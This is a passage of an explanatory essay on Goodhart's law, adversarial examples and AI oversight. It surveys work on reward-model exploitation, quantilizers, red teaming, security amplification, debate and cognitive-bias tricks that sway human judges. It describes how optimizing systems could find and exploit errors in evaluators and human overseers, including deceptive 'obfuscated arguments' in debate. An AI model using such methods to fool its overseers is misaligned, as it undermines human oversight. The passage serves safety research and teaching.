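- V and the error contribute equally to the variation in U, so on average each supplies half of the winner's score. The winner's V is about 2.3.

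The proxy overstates the winner's value by a factor of two. Still, an average candidate has a V of 0, and choosing by V directly would have yielded only 3.24. The chance that the winner is worse than an average candidate is about one in a thousand. With a million candidates, the winner's U rises to 6.9 and its V to 3.4. Reducing the evaluator's errors also helps. If they were half as large, the best of 1,000 would have a V of 2.9 and a U of 3.6. Anyone who takes U at face value will be disappointed, but they are still right to search, and to search more candidates if they can.

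This changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. Suppose they follow a standard Cauchy distribution. The largest of 1,000 such errors is typically around 460, while V rarely goes above 3, so the largest error determines which candidate wins. The winner's U is in the hundreds, but its V averages less than 0.01, and searching more candidates brings that average even closer to 0. Making every error ten times smaller barely helps, because the largest would still be around 46 and the winner's V would still average less than 0.1. Thomas Kwa and colleagues called this kind of failure "catastrophic Goodhart" in 2024.

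Both calculations assume that V and the error are independent, which is often unrealistic. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped that assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They found that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both the goal and the error are light-tailed. For a light-tailed goal and a heavy-tailed error, they constructed an example of overoptimization, in which the true objective falls as the search continues. The search can therefore be worse than useless, though one example doesn't establish how often this happens.

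*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) used this line of work to argue about AI systems in general and described three regimes. In the benign regime, the goal has a heavier tail than the error, and optimization stays useful. In the weak regime, the correlation between proxy and goal shrinks to zero among the highest-scoring candidates. In the strong regime, that correlation turns negative and the goal gets worse.

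However, the correlation is a poor guide to harm. In the normal example above, it is 0.71 across all candidates but only about 0.25 within the top 0.1%, and it shrinks toward zero as selection gets stricter, yet V keeps rising. Optimization in the weak regime is only less efficient in this example, although Maier and colleagues describe such optimization as useless.

They consider the strong regime a plausible default for general-purpose AI, for two reasons. Human preferences are complicated, so the error can grow along many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained, and nobody can measure the tails in advance. The first reason is somewhat persuasive, but the second only justifies caution, since not knowing which regime applies is not evidence for the worst one. They acknowledge that the underlying results cover specific families of distributions.

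Adversarial examples look much more like the heavy-tailed case. An evolutionary search raised a classifier's confidence to 99.99% without producing anything a person would call a digit, so the proxy rose while the true value, V, did not. But heavy tails needn't be the cause. Every picture within a tiny distance of the panda photograph still shows a panda, so V can't vary there and the search can select only for error.

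Sampling the errors also might not reveal heavy tails. In the hypothetical linear model with 150,528 inputs, random changes shift the score by amounts that are almost exactly normally distributed, while a step along the gradient shifts it by nearly 400 standard deviations. Best-of-1,000 sampling would never get near that, so a developer who tested only random inputs could find light tails and wrongly conclude that the arithmetic for the benign case applied.

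### High-dimensional inputs and "weird squiggles"

In October 2017, the AI researcher Sören Mindermann, posting as Sören Mind (2017), commented on Yudkowsky's article. His comment, *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"*, suggested that with AI the curse occurs mostly when V depends on high-level features of the world, such as whether people are happy, that are complicated functions of an enormous number of physical details. An AI system that estimates these features with a neural network can manipulate the details until the estimate is as high as possible. Mindermann called this "just the standard problem of adversarial examples".

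On this account, the curse requires a high-dimensional input, and Garrabrant's example is harmless because it has only two variables and no high-level feature to fake. The linear model supports this view, since the gradient step that breaks the model would shift the score by only 0.00014 if it had two inputs instead of 150,528.

Sören Mind added that a search can go wrong even without a flexible input, because with enough noisy data points the noise will take any value. Picking the best of many points amounts to an evolutionary search over inputs, whereas attackers usually follow the gradient. He also warned that if the feature people care about, V, is bounded and the noise is not, the most promising candidates will be those that maximize noise. Noise does dominate their scores, but how much V is lost again depends on the tails of the noise distribution. With normal noise, a stronger search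 still pushes a bounded V toward its upper bound.

Mindermann's comment reverses the MIRI view. If the curse occurs mainly where adversarial attacks work, then Goodhart's law in AI is largely a robustness problem, and a sufficiently robust model might remove most of it. Another comment on the Arbital article speculated along these lines that an agent maximizing your friend's values instead of yours would go wrong less badly than one maximizing a flawed proxy, perhaps because you and your friend recognize the same robust features and only weight them differently.

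Yudkowsky was pessimistic about getting robust models. In 2018, in an online debate about Paul Christiano's proposals for training AI systems to accept correction, he predicted that gradient descent would produce functions that mostly do what their developers trained them to do but contain "weird squiggles". He meant the kind of flaw that adversarial examples expose, where a model mislabels an input from outside the training data even though it looks like a typical training example. He did not think any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove the squiggles. He also doubted that Goodfellow would find a competitive training method that avoided them before someone built general AI, though he would have recommended giving Goodfellow $1 billion if Goodfellow could use it.

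He thought squiggles mattered because powerful optimization produces unusual inputs. Any output that achieves a difficult goal is strange compared with a random output, so a system that optimizes hard will keep taking its own components outside the conditions in which they worked. Christiano instead guessed that adversarial training would probably work against adversarial perturbations, given a large enough model and enough data.

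Goodhart's Curse can hold even if the prediction about squiggles is wrong. The curse is the statistical claim that selecting for a high score will tend to select errors, if errors exist. The prediction also depends on whether large networks must contain errors that are big enough and reachable enough to matter, which is an empirical question about how networks learn.

### Where adversarial examples fit among the kinds of Goodhart failure

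Garrabrant had meanwhile separated several mechanisms that people were calling Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, described a regulator who cares about a goal but can act only on a proxy. They listed four ways in which optimization can break the statistical relationship between the two:

- **Regressional.** The proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for noise. The normal example above is of this kind. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure.
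- **Extremal.** Selection pushes into a region where the relationship that the regulator observed no longer holds. A wind gauge, for example, may read too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for.
- **Causal.** The regulator's own intervention breaks the link. A teacher who changes the grades in the register raises the measure of learning without anyone learning more.
- **Adversarial.** Another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the regulator's choice of proxy. When the British authorities in India supposedly paid a bounty for dead cobras, people bred cobras to collect it.

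Manheim and Garrabrant do not discuss adversarial examples, so where these fit in their scheme is a matter of interpretation. Despite the shared name, the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law covers only some adversarial examples, because it requires a second agent with different goals. A spammer who alters a picture to get past a filter is such an agent. But when a developer runs gradient ascent on their own classifier, hoping for a good picture of a panda, and gets colored static, only the developer has goals.

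Most adversarial examples fit best under the extremal kind of Goodhart's law, in the subtype Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. A learned relationship is roughly accurate in the region the data came from, but selection moves outside that region. Suppose the true value of a design with size s is s − 0.01s³, and a model trained only on sizes from 0 to 1 predicts a value of s, which is never off by more than 1% in that range. A search for the highest prediction will make s as large as it can. The true value rises at first, peaks at about 3.8 when s is near 5.8, returns to zero at s = 10, and is −60 at s = 20, where the model predicts 20. The car predictor fails in the same way on a 10,000-horsepower engine.

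The panda picture is a slightly awkward fit because it is so close to an ordinary photograph, but it is close only in pixel values. Ordinary photographs don't contain that pattern of static. One could also argue that the picture is an example of the causal kind. Normally an animal in front of a camera determines the pixels, and the pixels determine the score. The attacker instead sets the pixels directly, much as the teacher sets the grades.

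Reinforcement learning against a reward model is harder to classify, because it may or may not involve a second agent. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a regulator who adds the proxy to an agent's existing goals as an incentive, after which the agent's own search causes an extremal failure. An AI system that already had goals when training began would fit this description. If training adjusts the weights of a network that has no goals yet, the failure is ordinary extremal Goodhart. Goodfellow's claim that maximizing reward resembles an attack requires only the second case, so it does not depend on the system scheming against anyone.

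The classification matters because picking the option with the highest score is right when errors are regressional and well-behaved, but a mistake when they are extremal. Even in the first case, one should expect the option's true value to be lower than its score.

### Proxies that measure the wrong thing accurately

Mindermann's suggestion that Goodhart's law might mostly come down to robustness faces a difficulty, because a proxy can fail badly even when it is measured correctly, as with the cleaning robot that closes its eyes. The philosopher Sven Neth's 2026 paper *Against Proxy Optimization* analyzes a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. The model has no noise and no classifier, and it represents a state of the world as a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. True utility depends on all the features, but the proxy depends on only some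 of them. Resources are limited, so at some point increasing one feature means reducing another.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if such a search settles on a state that maximizes the proxy, every feature missing from the proxy is at its minimum in that state. Otherwise the search could raise the proxy further by moving resources from a missing feature to an included one. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had made the same point informally when he wrote that an optimizer will often set variables left out of its objective to extreme values.

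In Neth's example, true utility is the sum of two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y). Neither can go below zero, and limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ to at most 20. True utility is highest when both features are about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends up with 4.25 of it and no beauty, however accurately it measures happiness. If both features started at 3, true utility falls from 6 to 4.25.

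The example also allows a rough test of the speculation about your friend's values. Suppose the optimizer counts both features but gives happiness twice its proper weight. It ends up with about 3.74 of happiness and 2.74 of beauty, for a true total of 6.47, which is less than 3% below the best possible. Leaving beauty out lowers the total by 36%. In this example, then, the commenter is right that wrong weights do little damage compared with missing features. The weights would have to be further off to do nearly as much damage as leaving beauty out.

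Neth notes that the harm does not always occur. If the world starts at 2 and 2, the same crude proxy improves it slightly, from 4 to 4.25, because beauty cannot fall below zero, which limits the loss. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had claimed that overoptimization eventually occurs under a condition they considered plausible. Neth objects that their theorem guarantees this only if the lowest possible values are low enough, and that their condition excludes any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get.

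Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and if reducing that feature to its minimum would leave the world worse off than it is now, whatever else improved. This condition seems plausible for most things that people forget to measure. Under Actual Balance, maximizing the proxy eventually does more harm than doing nothing, but Neth says that the result doesn't tell us how quickly the harm arrives or whether the proxy helps for a long time first.

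This confirms the MIRI view that Goodhart's law would still apply with a better classifier, since the harm here requires no misclassification. But it also means that adversarial examples are evidence for only part of the problem.

### What the view recommended

If a search will find whatever errors remain, developers can reduce the errors, keep the search near familiar cases, or make it stop early. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, MIRI's 2016 research agenda by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, proposed work on the last two.

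For the first, they wanted classifiers that detect when their training data leaves a question open. They retold an old parable in which the US Army trains a network to tell American tanks from Soviet ones. The network does suspiciously well because all the Soviet tanks were photographed in sunshine and all the American ones under clouds, so it has learned to measure brightness. A better system would detect that its training data included no Soviet tanks on cloudy days and request clarification.

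One existing method, "Knows What It Knows" (KWIK) learning, keeps every hypothesis that fits the data so far. In the tank case, these would include "the user cares about tank type" and "the user cares about brightness". When the hypotheses disagree about a new picture, the system declines to answer and asks for a label, which rules out some of the hypotheses. Under certain conditions, it makes no serious errors and asks for only a limited number of labels.

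Those conditions are strict, however. Researchers had efficient versions only for simple sets of hypotheses, nothing like a neural network, and one of the hypotheses has to be correct. Jessica Taylor, the agenda's lead author, pointed out in a 2016 talk, which MIRI published as *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, that the real universe won't be among your hypotheses because they have to fit in your head.

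Taylor and colleagues discussed adversarial examples under another heading, conservative concepts. Suppose developers show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects and ask it to make a screwdriver. The obvious method is to train a classifier and then build whatever it most confidently labels a screwdriver. They cited Goodfellow's work as evidence that this produces strange edge cases, because the training set lacks the non-screwdrivers that would have ruled those cases out. They thought adversarial training had not solved the problem, because people find it hard to label weird examples correctly and many models still had further adversarial examples after training on many of them.

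A conservative concept would exclude unusual cases while still allowing new ones. It can't be the simplest possible concept, which for screwdrivers may include extremely tiny ones, or the narrowest, which would include only the original 10,000 screwdrivers. In an example from Taylor's talk, a conservative system might reject some good sandwiches but would not accept a toxic one.

She presented the panda that GoogLeNet classified as a gibbon as a present-day case of the same problem. The comparison is only partly right. A toxic sandwich is still a sandwich, so the request left something out. The altered image still shows a panda, so the fault was in the classifier rather than the request. Conservatism might help with both problems if the system can tell what is unusual. Taylor and colleagues considered using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input to its main features, to check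 that a new object resembles the training examples, but they warned that the autoencoder may have adversarial examples of its own.

They called the second option, stopping early, mild optimization. A system should achieve its goal pretty well and then stop looking for better ways. Setting a threshold isn't enough. If someone asks for at least 1,234,567 paperclips with 99.9% certainty, the first plan a clever system considers might be to make as many paperclips as physically possible, which would meet the threshold.

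Taylor had proposed quantilizers as an alternative to maximizers in 2015. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, ranks them by how likely they are to succeed, and picks at random from, for example, the top 1%. No action can then be more than 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution. If that distribution has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a disastrous action, the quantilizer has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing one. A maximizer might choose a disastrous action every time, because it searches for the highest score and errors can inflate that action's score.

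In the numerical example with normal errors, a random choice from the top 1% has an average V of about 1.9, a modest loss compared with 2.3 for the best of 1,000. With Cauchy errors, the average V is about 0.03. The quantilizer avoids whatever harm lies at the extremes, but it can't select for V when the proxy's high scores are nearly all errors.

The main weakness of quantilization, according to Taylor and colleagues, is its need for a trusted distribution of actions. Actions drawn from this distribution have to be safe, and a random action from its top 1% has to be good enough to do the job. For a task that people already do, their past behavior might serve as the distribution. For something nobody has managed, such as curing a disease, successful actions may make up far less than 1% of any distribution people would trust. Narrowing the selection to reach them weakens the safety guarantee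 in proportion. If only the top one-millionth is used, an action can become a million times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution.

Nine years later, Maier and colleagues similarly called for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose systems, either by stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin or by restricting what the model can represent. But they also argued that nobody can locate in advance the point where more optimization starts to do harm, and without some estimate of that point, nobody can say how large the margin should be.

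## The claim that overseers can be fooled in the same way

Developers who distrust a reward model could ask people for their judgments directly. That helps only if people are harder to fool than the model, which several writers doubted between 2016 and 2018. Like a reward model, a person judges complicated inputs, has seen only a small fraction of the possible ones, and makes mistakes that someone else can look for. A system trained to win a person's approval may therefore be searching for that person's errors. These errors may also be harder to repair than a classifier's. Anyone can supply the right label when GoogLeNet labels a panda a gibbon, but there may be nobody to correct an overseer who decides what counts as right.

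### Looking for catastrophes in advance

Paul Christiano, who disagreed with Yudkowsky about "weird squiggles", wrote a series of essays on this problem in 2016. In May he asked how to train a system that must never fail badly, such as a self-driving car that must never speed through a residential street and hit someone. In ordinary training, a system learns from its mistakes, which doesn't help when even one mistake is unacceptable.

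He proposed adding a red team, an adversary that tries to make the system fail before the world does. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The adversary plays the part of the world, inventing a situation and responding to whatever the system does.
2. An overseer reads the transcript and decides whether the system made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation that it should have been able to handle.
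3. If it did, the transcript goes into the training data and the game starts again. The system acts in the real world only after the adversary has failed a set number of times.

Because the overseer judges imaginary transcripts, training can start before the system has done anything real. But the overseer has to recognize a catastrophe from a description. Christiano thought that a person could do this for weak systems, but that a powerful system might take a disastrous action that looked harmless. He therefore wanted the overseer to be a team of people and AI systems that was more capable than the system being trained.

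Christiano did not think red teams would be enough on their own, mainly because some failures are too rare to find. In 2018 he illustrated this by supposing that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to find. The 25th would then take a little over a year, and a search a thousand times faster would find only about ten more in the same time. The real world is far more complicated than any training procedure, so it will produce kinds of failure that the red team never found. He considered this difficulty with worst cases one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with current methods might be impossible.

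He suggested making the adversary's job easier, for example by giving it more information about the system. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues later tried the general approach on a language-generation task in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), using a tool to help people search for failures.

### Restricting what the overseer sees

A red team attacks the system being trained and assumes the overseer's verdict is correct, but in October 2016 Christiano considered attacks on the overseer. He argued that human judgment goes badly wrong on some inputs, whether because of trickery, threats, a bug in the software that displays the question, or something stranger. Optimizing hard for a person's approval will probably lead to those inputs, and a model that learns to imitate the person will inherit the same weaknesses. Goodfellow made the same argument about reward models a year later.

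Christiano measured an overseer's security by how hard it is to find an input that makes the overseer behave badly. This is more useful than counting bad inputs, since it doesn't matter if millions exist as long as no feasible search can find one. He used the term "security amplification" for making these inputs harder to find.

Adding more overseers isn't enough. *Universality and Security Amplification*, his later essay, distinguishes occasional lapses from attacks, which are messages that reliably make someone stop cooperating. Suppose each of three people has a destructive urge on one random day in a million. On any given day, the chance that two of them have it is about three in a trillion, so a majority vote is very safe. But if an argument persuades one of them to sabotage the project, and they all reason alike, it will persuade the other two. Goodfellow's attack on the average of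 twelve networks worked for much the same reason.

Christiano's solution, which he called meta-execution, was to prevent any one person from seeing the whole input. Many people, or copies of a model trained to imitate a person, each handle a small piece and pass on a summary. In his example, an overseer fails whenever they read the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one copy sees only the word "playing", another sees only "solitaire", and a third learns that some activity is not taking place. The group can work out what the phrase means although nobody has read it. An attacker would have to get a member of the group to produce the phrase while handling an innocent-looking piece, and members can make that harder by varying their wording at random.

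*Universality and Security Amplification* tries to make this precise. Let μ(Q) be the probability that Christiano, asked to pick a question at random, would pick Q. The complexity of Q is −log μ(Q), so a one-in-a-million question has a complexity of about 20 bits. He hopes that every question above some low level of complexity can be broken into simpler ones, and that the simplest attack on a person is above that level. If so, the pieces that people see will all be safe.

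The pieces should be simpler because many large questions share the same small ones. Knowing when an event happened, for example, could help to answer whether it caused the Great Depression or whether it resulted from the Spanish flu. Suppose Christiano picks a question half the time by first picking a larger one and then one of its 16 parts. The probability of a given part is then at least 1/32 of the combined probability of all the larger questions it could have come from. If there are 1,000 of these, all equally likely, the part is about 31 times as likely as any one of them, or 5 bits simpler. Christiano did not think this definition was right, and expected that someone could improve on it.

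He also estimated how much testing people could do. Ten people each writing a question every 30 seconds would produce about two million a year, and targeting likely attacks might make the search 10 to 1,000 times more efficient. They could then check the equivalent of 100 million random questions, and he would be surprised if they found an attack on a careful, well-briefed overseer. But he felt "pretty unsafe" assuming that 10³⁰ questions would include no attacks, and he did not know where between the two numbers attacks would start to appear.

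The evidence from classifiers gives reason to worry about that gap. Random noise would practically never break the hypothetical linear model, but one gradient step would. People are harder to attack than networks because nobody can compute a gradient through a person's brain. But a reward model trained on a person's judgments does have a gradient, and if the model shares that person's errors, an attacker could find inputs that fool the model and try them on the person.

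Breaking up questions also limits what the overseer can do. Someone who translates French by feel may be unable to explain how they do it, so dividing a sentence among people who each see a few words will make the translation worse. After enough rounds of division, the group may know no French and have to consult a dictionary. Christiano called the result an impoverished overseer, able to answer only the billion or so most common questions. It was unclear whether enough copies of such an overseer could solve arbitrarily difficult problems.

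Some attacks might survive security amplification. A bad argument could be convincing as a whole and remain convincing when the overseer reviewed each step of their own reasoning, then the steps of that review, and so on. Christiano could not think of a plausible example, and wasn't sure that such an argument should be called unreasonable. Security amplification would also remove only the weaknesses that came from people, leaving any that training had added. It was not meant to protect an overseer from the agent they were training. Christiano wanted to use the more secure system afterwards, to score the results of a large search. He later concluded that meta-execution could not solve the problem by itself.

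### A judge who hears both sides

Developers could give the overseer help from a second AI system instead of shielding them from attacks. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue in front of a human judge. Each system states an answer to a question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. One wins only if the other loses, so each is rewarded for exposing the other's mistakes. The proposal rests on the single claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

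Like meta-execution, debate reduces what a person has to check. Suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can't count them, but Alice also has to say how many lie in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of these two counts is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues proved that a judge with modest computing power could in theory settle a very large class of problems this way if both sides play perfectly. The proof assumes a judge who follows the rules, and they called the comparison with people an analogy.

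People may not be good enough judges. Irving and colleagues discussed belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other may not be able to correct it, since the rebuttal may depend on facts that both debaters know but the judge rejects. Irving and colleagues suggested picking better judges, training them, changing their instructions, taking a majority vote, or finding out which questions people can't judge. A vote would help with scattered errors but not with a prejudice that most judges share. They also expected strong debaters to learn to influence belief bias, which would help judges reach the truth only if the bias is easier to reduce than to increase.

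"AI safety via debate" also considers cruder attacks. A sufficiently capable system might be able to talk a person into doing something dangerous, but the paper considers a single short sentence unlikely to be enough. If statements are short, a debater, Alice, needs several of them, and her opponent, Bob, can win by pointing out what she is doing. This protection fails if Alice needs only one statement or if Bob doesn't notice. The paper concedes that training a superhuman system to be convincing "sounds dangerous" and resembles training it to deceive. It leaves the question of whether people are good enough judges to experiments, and notes that an honest admission of ignorance would be fine but successful lies could be disastrous.

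"AI safety via debate" used a neural network as the judge in an experiment. The judge learned to recognize MNIST digits from only six randomly chosen non-black pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image, one honest and one lying, then argued for different digits by taking turns to reveal three pixels each. They could not lie about a pixel but could choose misleading ones. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could use whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best. With four pixels instead of six, debate raised the judge's accuracy from 48.2% to 85.2%.

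Both debaters were optimizing against a fixed learned judge, which is what the safety argument warns about, but the judge's verdicts became more accurate. A search for the judge's errors may therefore do less damage when an equally strong search opposes it. The liar still won on 11.1% of the images, often by passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues suspected that the rule against revealing black pixels was responsible, because an honest debater could not point to a gap where an 8 would have had ink. The judge's accuracy depended heavily on the rules of the debate. When the liar did not have to commit to one digit in advance, the honest debater's success rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

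Results with human judges have been mixed. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) describes earlier experiments in which debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions about short stories. In its own debates, judges could question the debaters and decide when to stop, and accuracy improved. Its judges also could not read the story at all, which gave the debaters more to contribute. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that debate with language models as judges gave no significant gain over asking the judge directly unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

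The central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, also has a direct counterexample. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that Beth Barnes and Christiano found "obfuscated arguments" in 2020. In these cases, the dishonest debater makes a long, complicated argument that the honest debater can't rebut briefly. Lying is then easier than refuting the lie, whatever the judge's biases.

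### Whether human values have adversarial inputs

All these proposals assume that people's values are sound and that the danger is misleading them about the facts. The cryptographer Wei Dai questioned that assumption in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018). Machine-learning systems have trouble with adversarial examples and with inputs unlike their training data, and Dai saw no reason to think human values are any different. If they aren't, even an AI system trying to do what its user wants could accidentally corrupt the user's values by putting the user in situations that nothing had prepared them for.

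In the discussion that followed, Dai said the comparison had changed his mind. He had thought of human values as software with a few bugs in rare cases, but he now suspected that people behave sensibly only in a small, poorly defined region of possible situations. This resembles what Goodfellow and colleagues found on MNIST, where the network confidently assigned digits to almost any random noise. But the resemblance is not evidence, because researchers can feed a network 10,000 meaningless images and count its errors, whereas people disagree about what would count as an error in someone's values.

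One respondent, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, thought the analogy weaker than it looked, because people can reason explicitly and often know when they are out of their depth, so they should be able to notice many adversarial inputs. The respondent added that explicit reasoning has served people well in environments very different from the one in which they evolved, while image classifiers fail on pictures almost identical to their training data. Dai agreed that intuition and reasoning can check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction, as in wishful thinking, or a person can be so confident in one that it overrides the other. He thought this safeguard was often good enough against other people, though it sometimes failed, as with cults and conspiracy theories, and he doubted that it would withstand stronger optimization.

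The respondent also argued that researchers who plan to improve safety step by step, as AI systems become more capable, can leave the problem for later. Dai accepted this as a strategy, but wanted the researchers at least to acknowledge that someone would have to solve it. Christiano agreed that people behave badly on some inputs, but asked what else the analogy added, since the possible remedies for people seemed quite different from those for networks.

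Postponing the problem is reasonable if near-future systems are too weak to find such inputs and if people will notice when that changes. The second condition is harder to meet, because someone whose values have been corrupted would presumably endorse the result.

### Adversarial images and human eyes

Researchers can test part of the analogy on human vision. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues, including Goodfellow, tested whether images that fool networks also fool people. Because errors often carry over from one model to another, they attacked ten image classifiers at once. They first added a layer to each classifier that blurred the edges of the picture roughly as the eye does.

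Thirty-eight people took part. In each trial, a picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a burst of random patterns to cut short further processing. The participant then had a little over two seconds to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The attack changed pixel values by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, about an eighth of the range and far more than in the panda picture. People could see the changes, but with unlimited time they would still have recognized the original animal.

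Two comparisons make the experiment informative:

- A noisy picture is harder to recognize whatever the noise contains. The researchers therefore also showed pictures with the same adversarial pattern turned upside down, which degrades them about as much without pushing the networks toward the wrong class.
- In some trials neither answer was right. The participant might see an airplane that the researchers had altered to look like a dog to the networks, and have to choose between cat and dog. If the pattern affects which wrong answer people choose, it must be doing more than hiding the object. The change here was slightly larger, up to 40.

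Elsayed and colleagues found that the adversarial patterns did influence people's answers. People therefore make some of the same errors that a search finds in networks, at least at a glance. The researchers had searched only for images that fooled ten networks, yet some of the effect carried over to people. An attacker with a better model of human vision might influence people more.

The researchers had explained beforehand why either result would matter. If people had resisted the attack, that would have proved that a robust recognizer is possible, and engineers could have tried to copy whatever protected them. If people could be fooled too, the researchers suggested, security research should perhaps focus less on making models robust and more on building systems that stay secure even with fallible parts. Christiano had already proposed something like this for human overseers in 2016.

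But an overseer who reviews a plan has much more than 63 milliseconds. Elsayed and colleagues kept the exposure short partly to limit the brain's use of feedback, so that people would process images more as a network does. This removed the slower checking that Dai's respondent had relied on. The experiment is therefore good evidence that human perception has adversarial inputs, but very weak evidence that careful judgment does. If the images had fooled no one, that wouldn't have shown that judgment is safe either, because an argument can mislead people without a misleading image.

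### Tricks that sway a considered verdict

A recent experiment comes closer to what an overseer does. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one debate about a detective story. One language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and participants earned a bonus for choosing correctly. In most debates, one side used one of four tricks: longer arguments, unnecessary jargon, logical fallacies, or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to give too much weight to what they hear first. The researchers varied whether the honest or dishonest side used the trick, so they could separate its effect from the effect of being right.

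The tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Moving a trick from one side to the other would change the vote by about 17 points. Each of the four tricks had an estimated effect between 7 and 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own, so it's unclear from this study which of them worked.

The stories were hard, which probably made people easier to sway, since people with little to go on may rely on style more than they would in a case they understood. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, on average little better than chance. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to speaking order. But there were only four stories, and the order never changed within a story, so two of them may have been harder than the others.

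Some evidence suggests that people can protect themselves by noticing an attack. Participants who correctly identified the side using a trick chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, only 30% identified it, and participants answered the question about tricks after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already decided against it.

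Liu and colleagues searched only lightly for these debates. They tried each one on six language models and kept it if the trick moved at least one model's verdict in the intended direction and none the other way. Otherwise they generated a new version. As with the altered images, they selected examples that worked on machines and then found that these also affected people. They also told the debaters which tricks to use, so the experiment does not show whether a system trained only to win would discover such tricks.

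## Objections to the analogy, and the replies

Most critics of the safety argument agreed that learned models are easy to fool. But they doubted that we can learn much about an AI system in training from research on fooling image classifiers, or thought developers could keep such a system from exploiting an evaluator's errors.

### An attacker with strange rules

By 2018, computer scientists had published dozens of defenses against adversarial examples, and nearly all were designed to stop an attacker who receives a random image and may change it only slightly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) asked who would attack this way. Goodfellow, a co-author, had already conceded that small changes were not the real problem for alignment.

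Real attackers usually aren't limited to undetectable changes. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers only need to follow the fight. A spammer can write any message that still advertises the product. An attacker who wants a voice assistant to unlock a door needs a sound that nobody in the room finds suspicious. A thief can show anything to a stolen phone's face-recognition camera. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need an undetectable change, and found no compelling case.

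The defense papers often mentioned an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

They also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Many of the defenses made the model less accurate on ordinary images, and so more vulnerable to this attack. They then took the best defense available for MNIST, which nobody had broken under the attack rules it was designed for, and tested it against attacks outside those rules. When they altered only the background around each digit, the model's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a randomly placed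 line across the image also fooled the model, after a median of six tries.

This is a strong objection to the claim that such defenses make real systems more secure, but it doesn't weaken most of the safety argument. A reward maximizer's behavior doesn't have to look like a given example, so the maximizer resembles the spammer or the thief more than the attacker in the defense papers. Gilmer and colleagues themselves called adversarial robustness an instance of Goodhart's law.

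The objection does weaken some of the evidence, however. If robustness to small changes doesn't help a classifier when someone draws a line across a digit, it is probably weak evidence about how a reward model will handle strange behavior. Goodfellow and colleagues had hoped that solving this toy problem would help with others, but by 2018 the best solutions mostly optimized the toy measure directly and did not seem to carry over. The many failed defenses against small changes also don't prove that nobody can defend a reward model.

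The stop sign example also suggests that an optimizer may have easier options than fooling a network, such as putting a bag over the sign, which is much like the cleaning robot closing its eyes.

Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors, who argued that a model that makes more mistakes should be easier to attack. In a section giving his own view, he replied that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, not on how much of the input space they fill. The fast gradient sign method, for example, finds errors with very high probability in a set of images that has no volume in the input space.

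He also thought developers should decide how much ordinary accuracy to give up for robustness based on how often they expect an attacker. In one comparison, a hardened model was better than an undefended one only if an attacker was present at least 7.1% of the time. By that reasoning, reward models are an extreme case, because the optimizer is present throughout training.

### Birds, bicycles and a prize

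Two months later, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest that dropped the limit on the size of the change. Christiano and Goodfellow were among the co-authors. A model would look at a picture and answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. The goal was a model that never makes a confident mistake. The proposed rules were roughly as follows:

1. A defender submits a model, including its code and weights, for attackers to inspect. On a private set of ordinary pictures, the model may abstain on up to 20% and must get the rest right.
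2. A review board chooses promising defenses and offers a small prize for breaking each one.
3. Attackers submit any pictures they like, up to ten a day per team. A picture breaks the defense if all the human judges agree that it clearly shows a bird and the model answers "bicycle", or the reverse. Abstaining is never a mistake.
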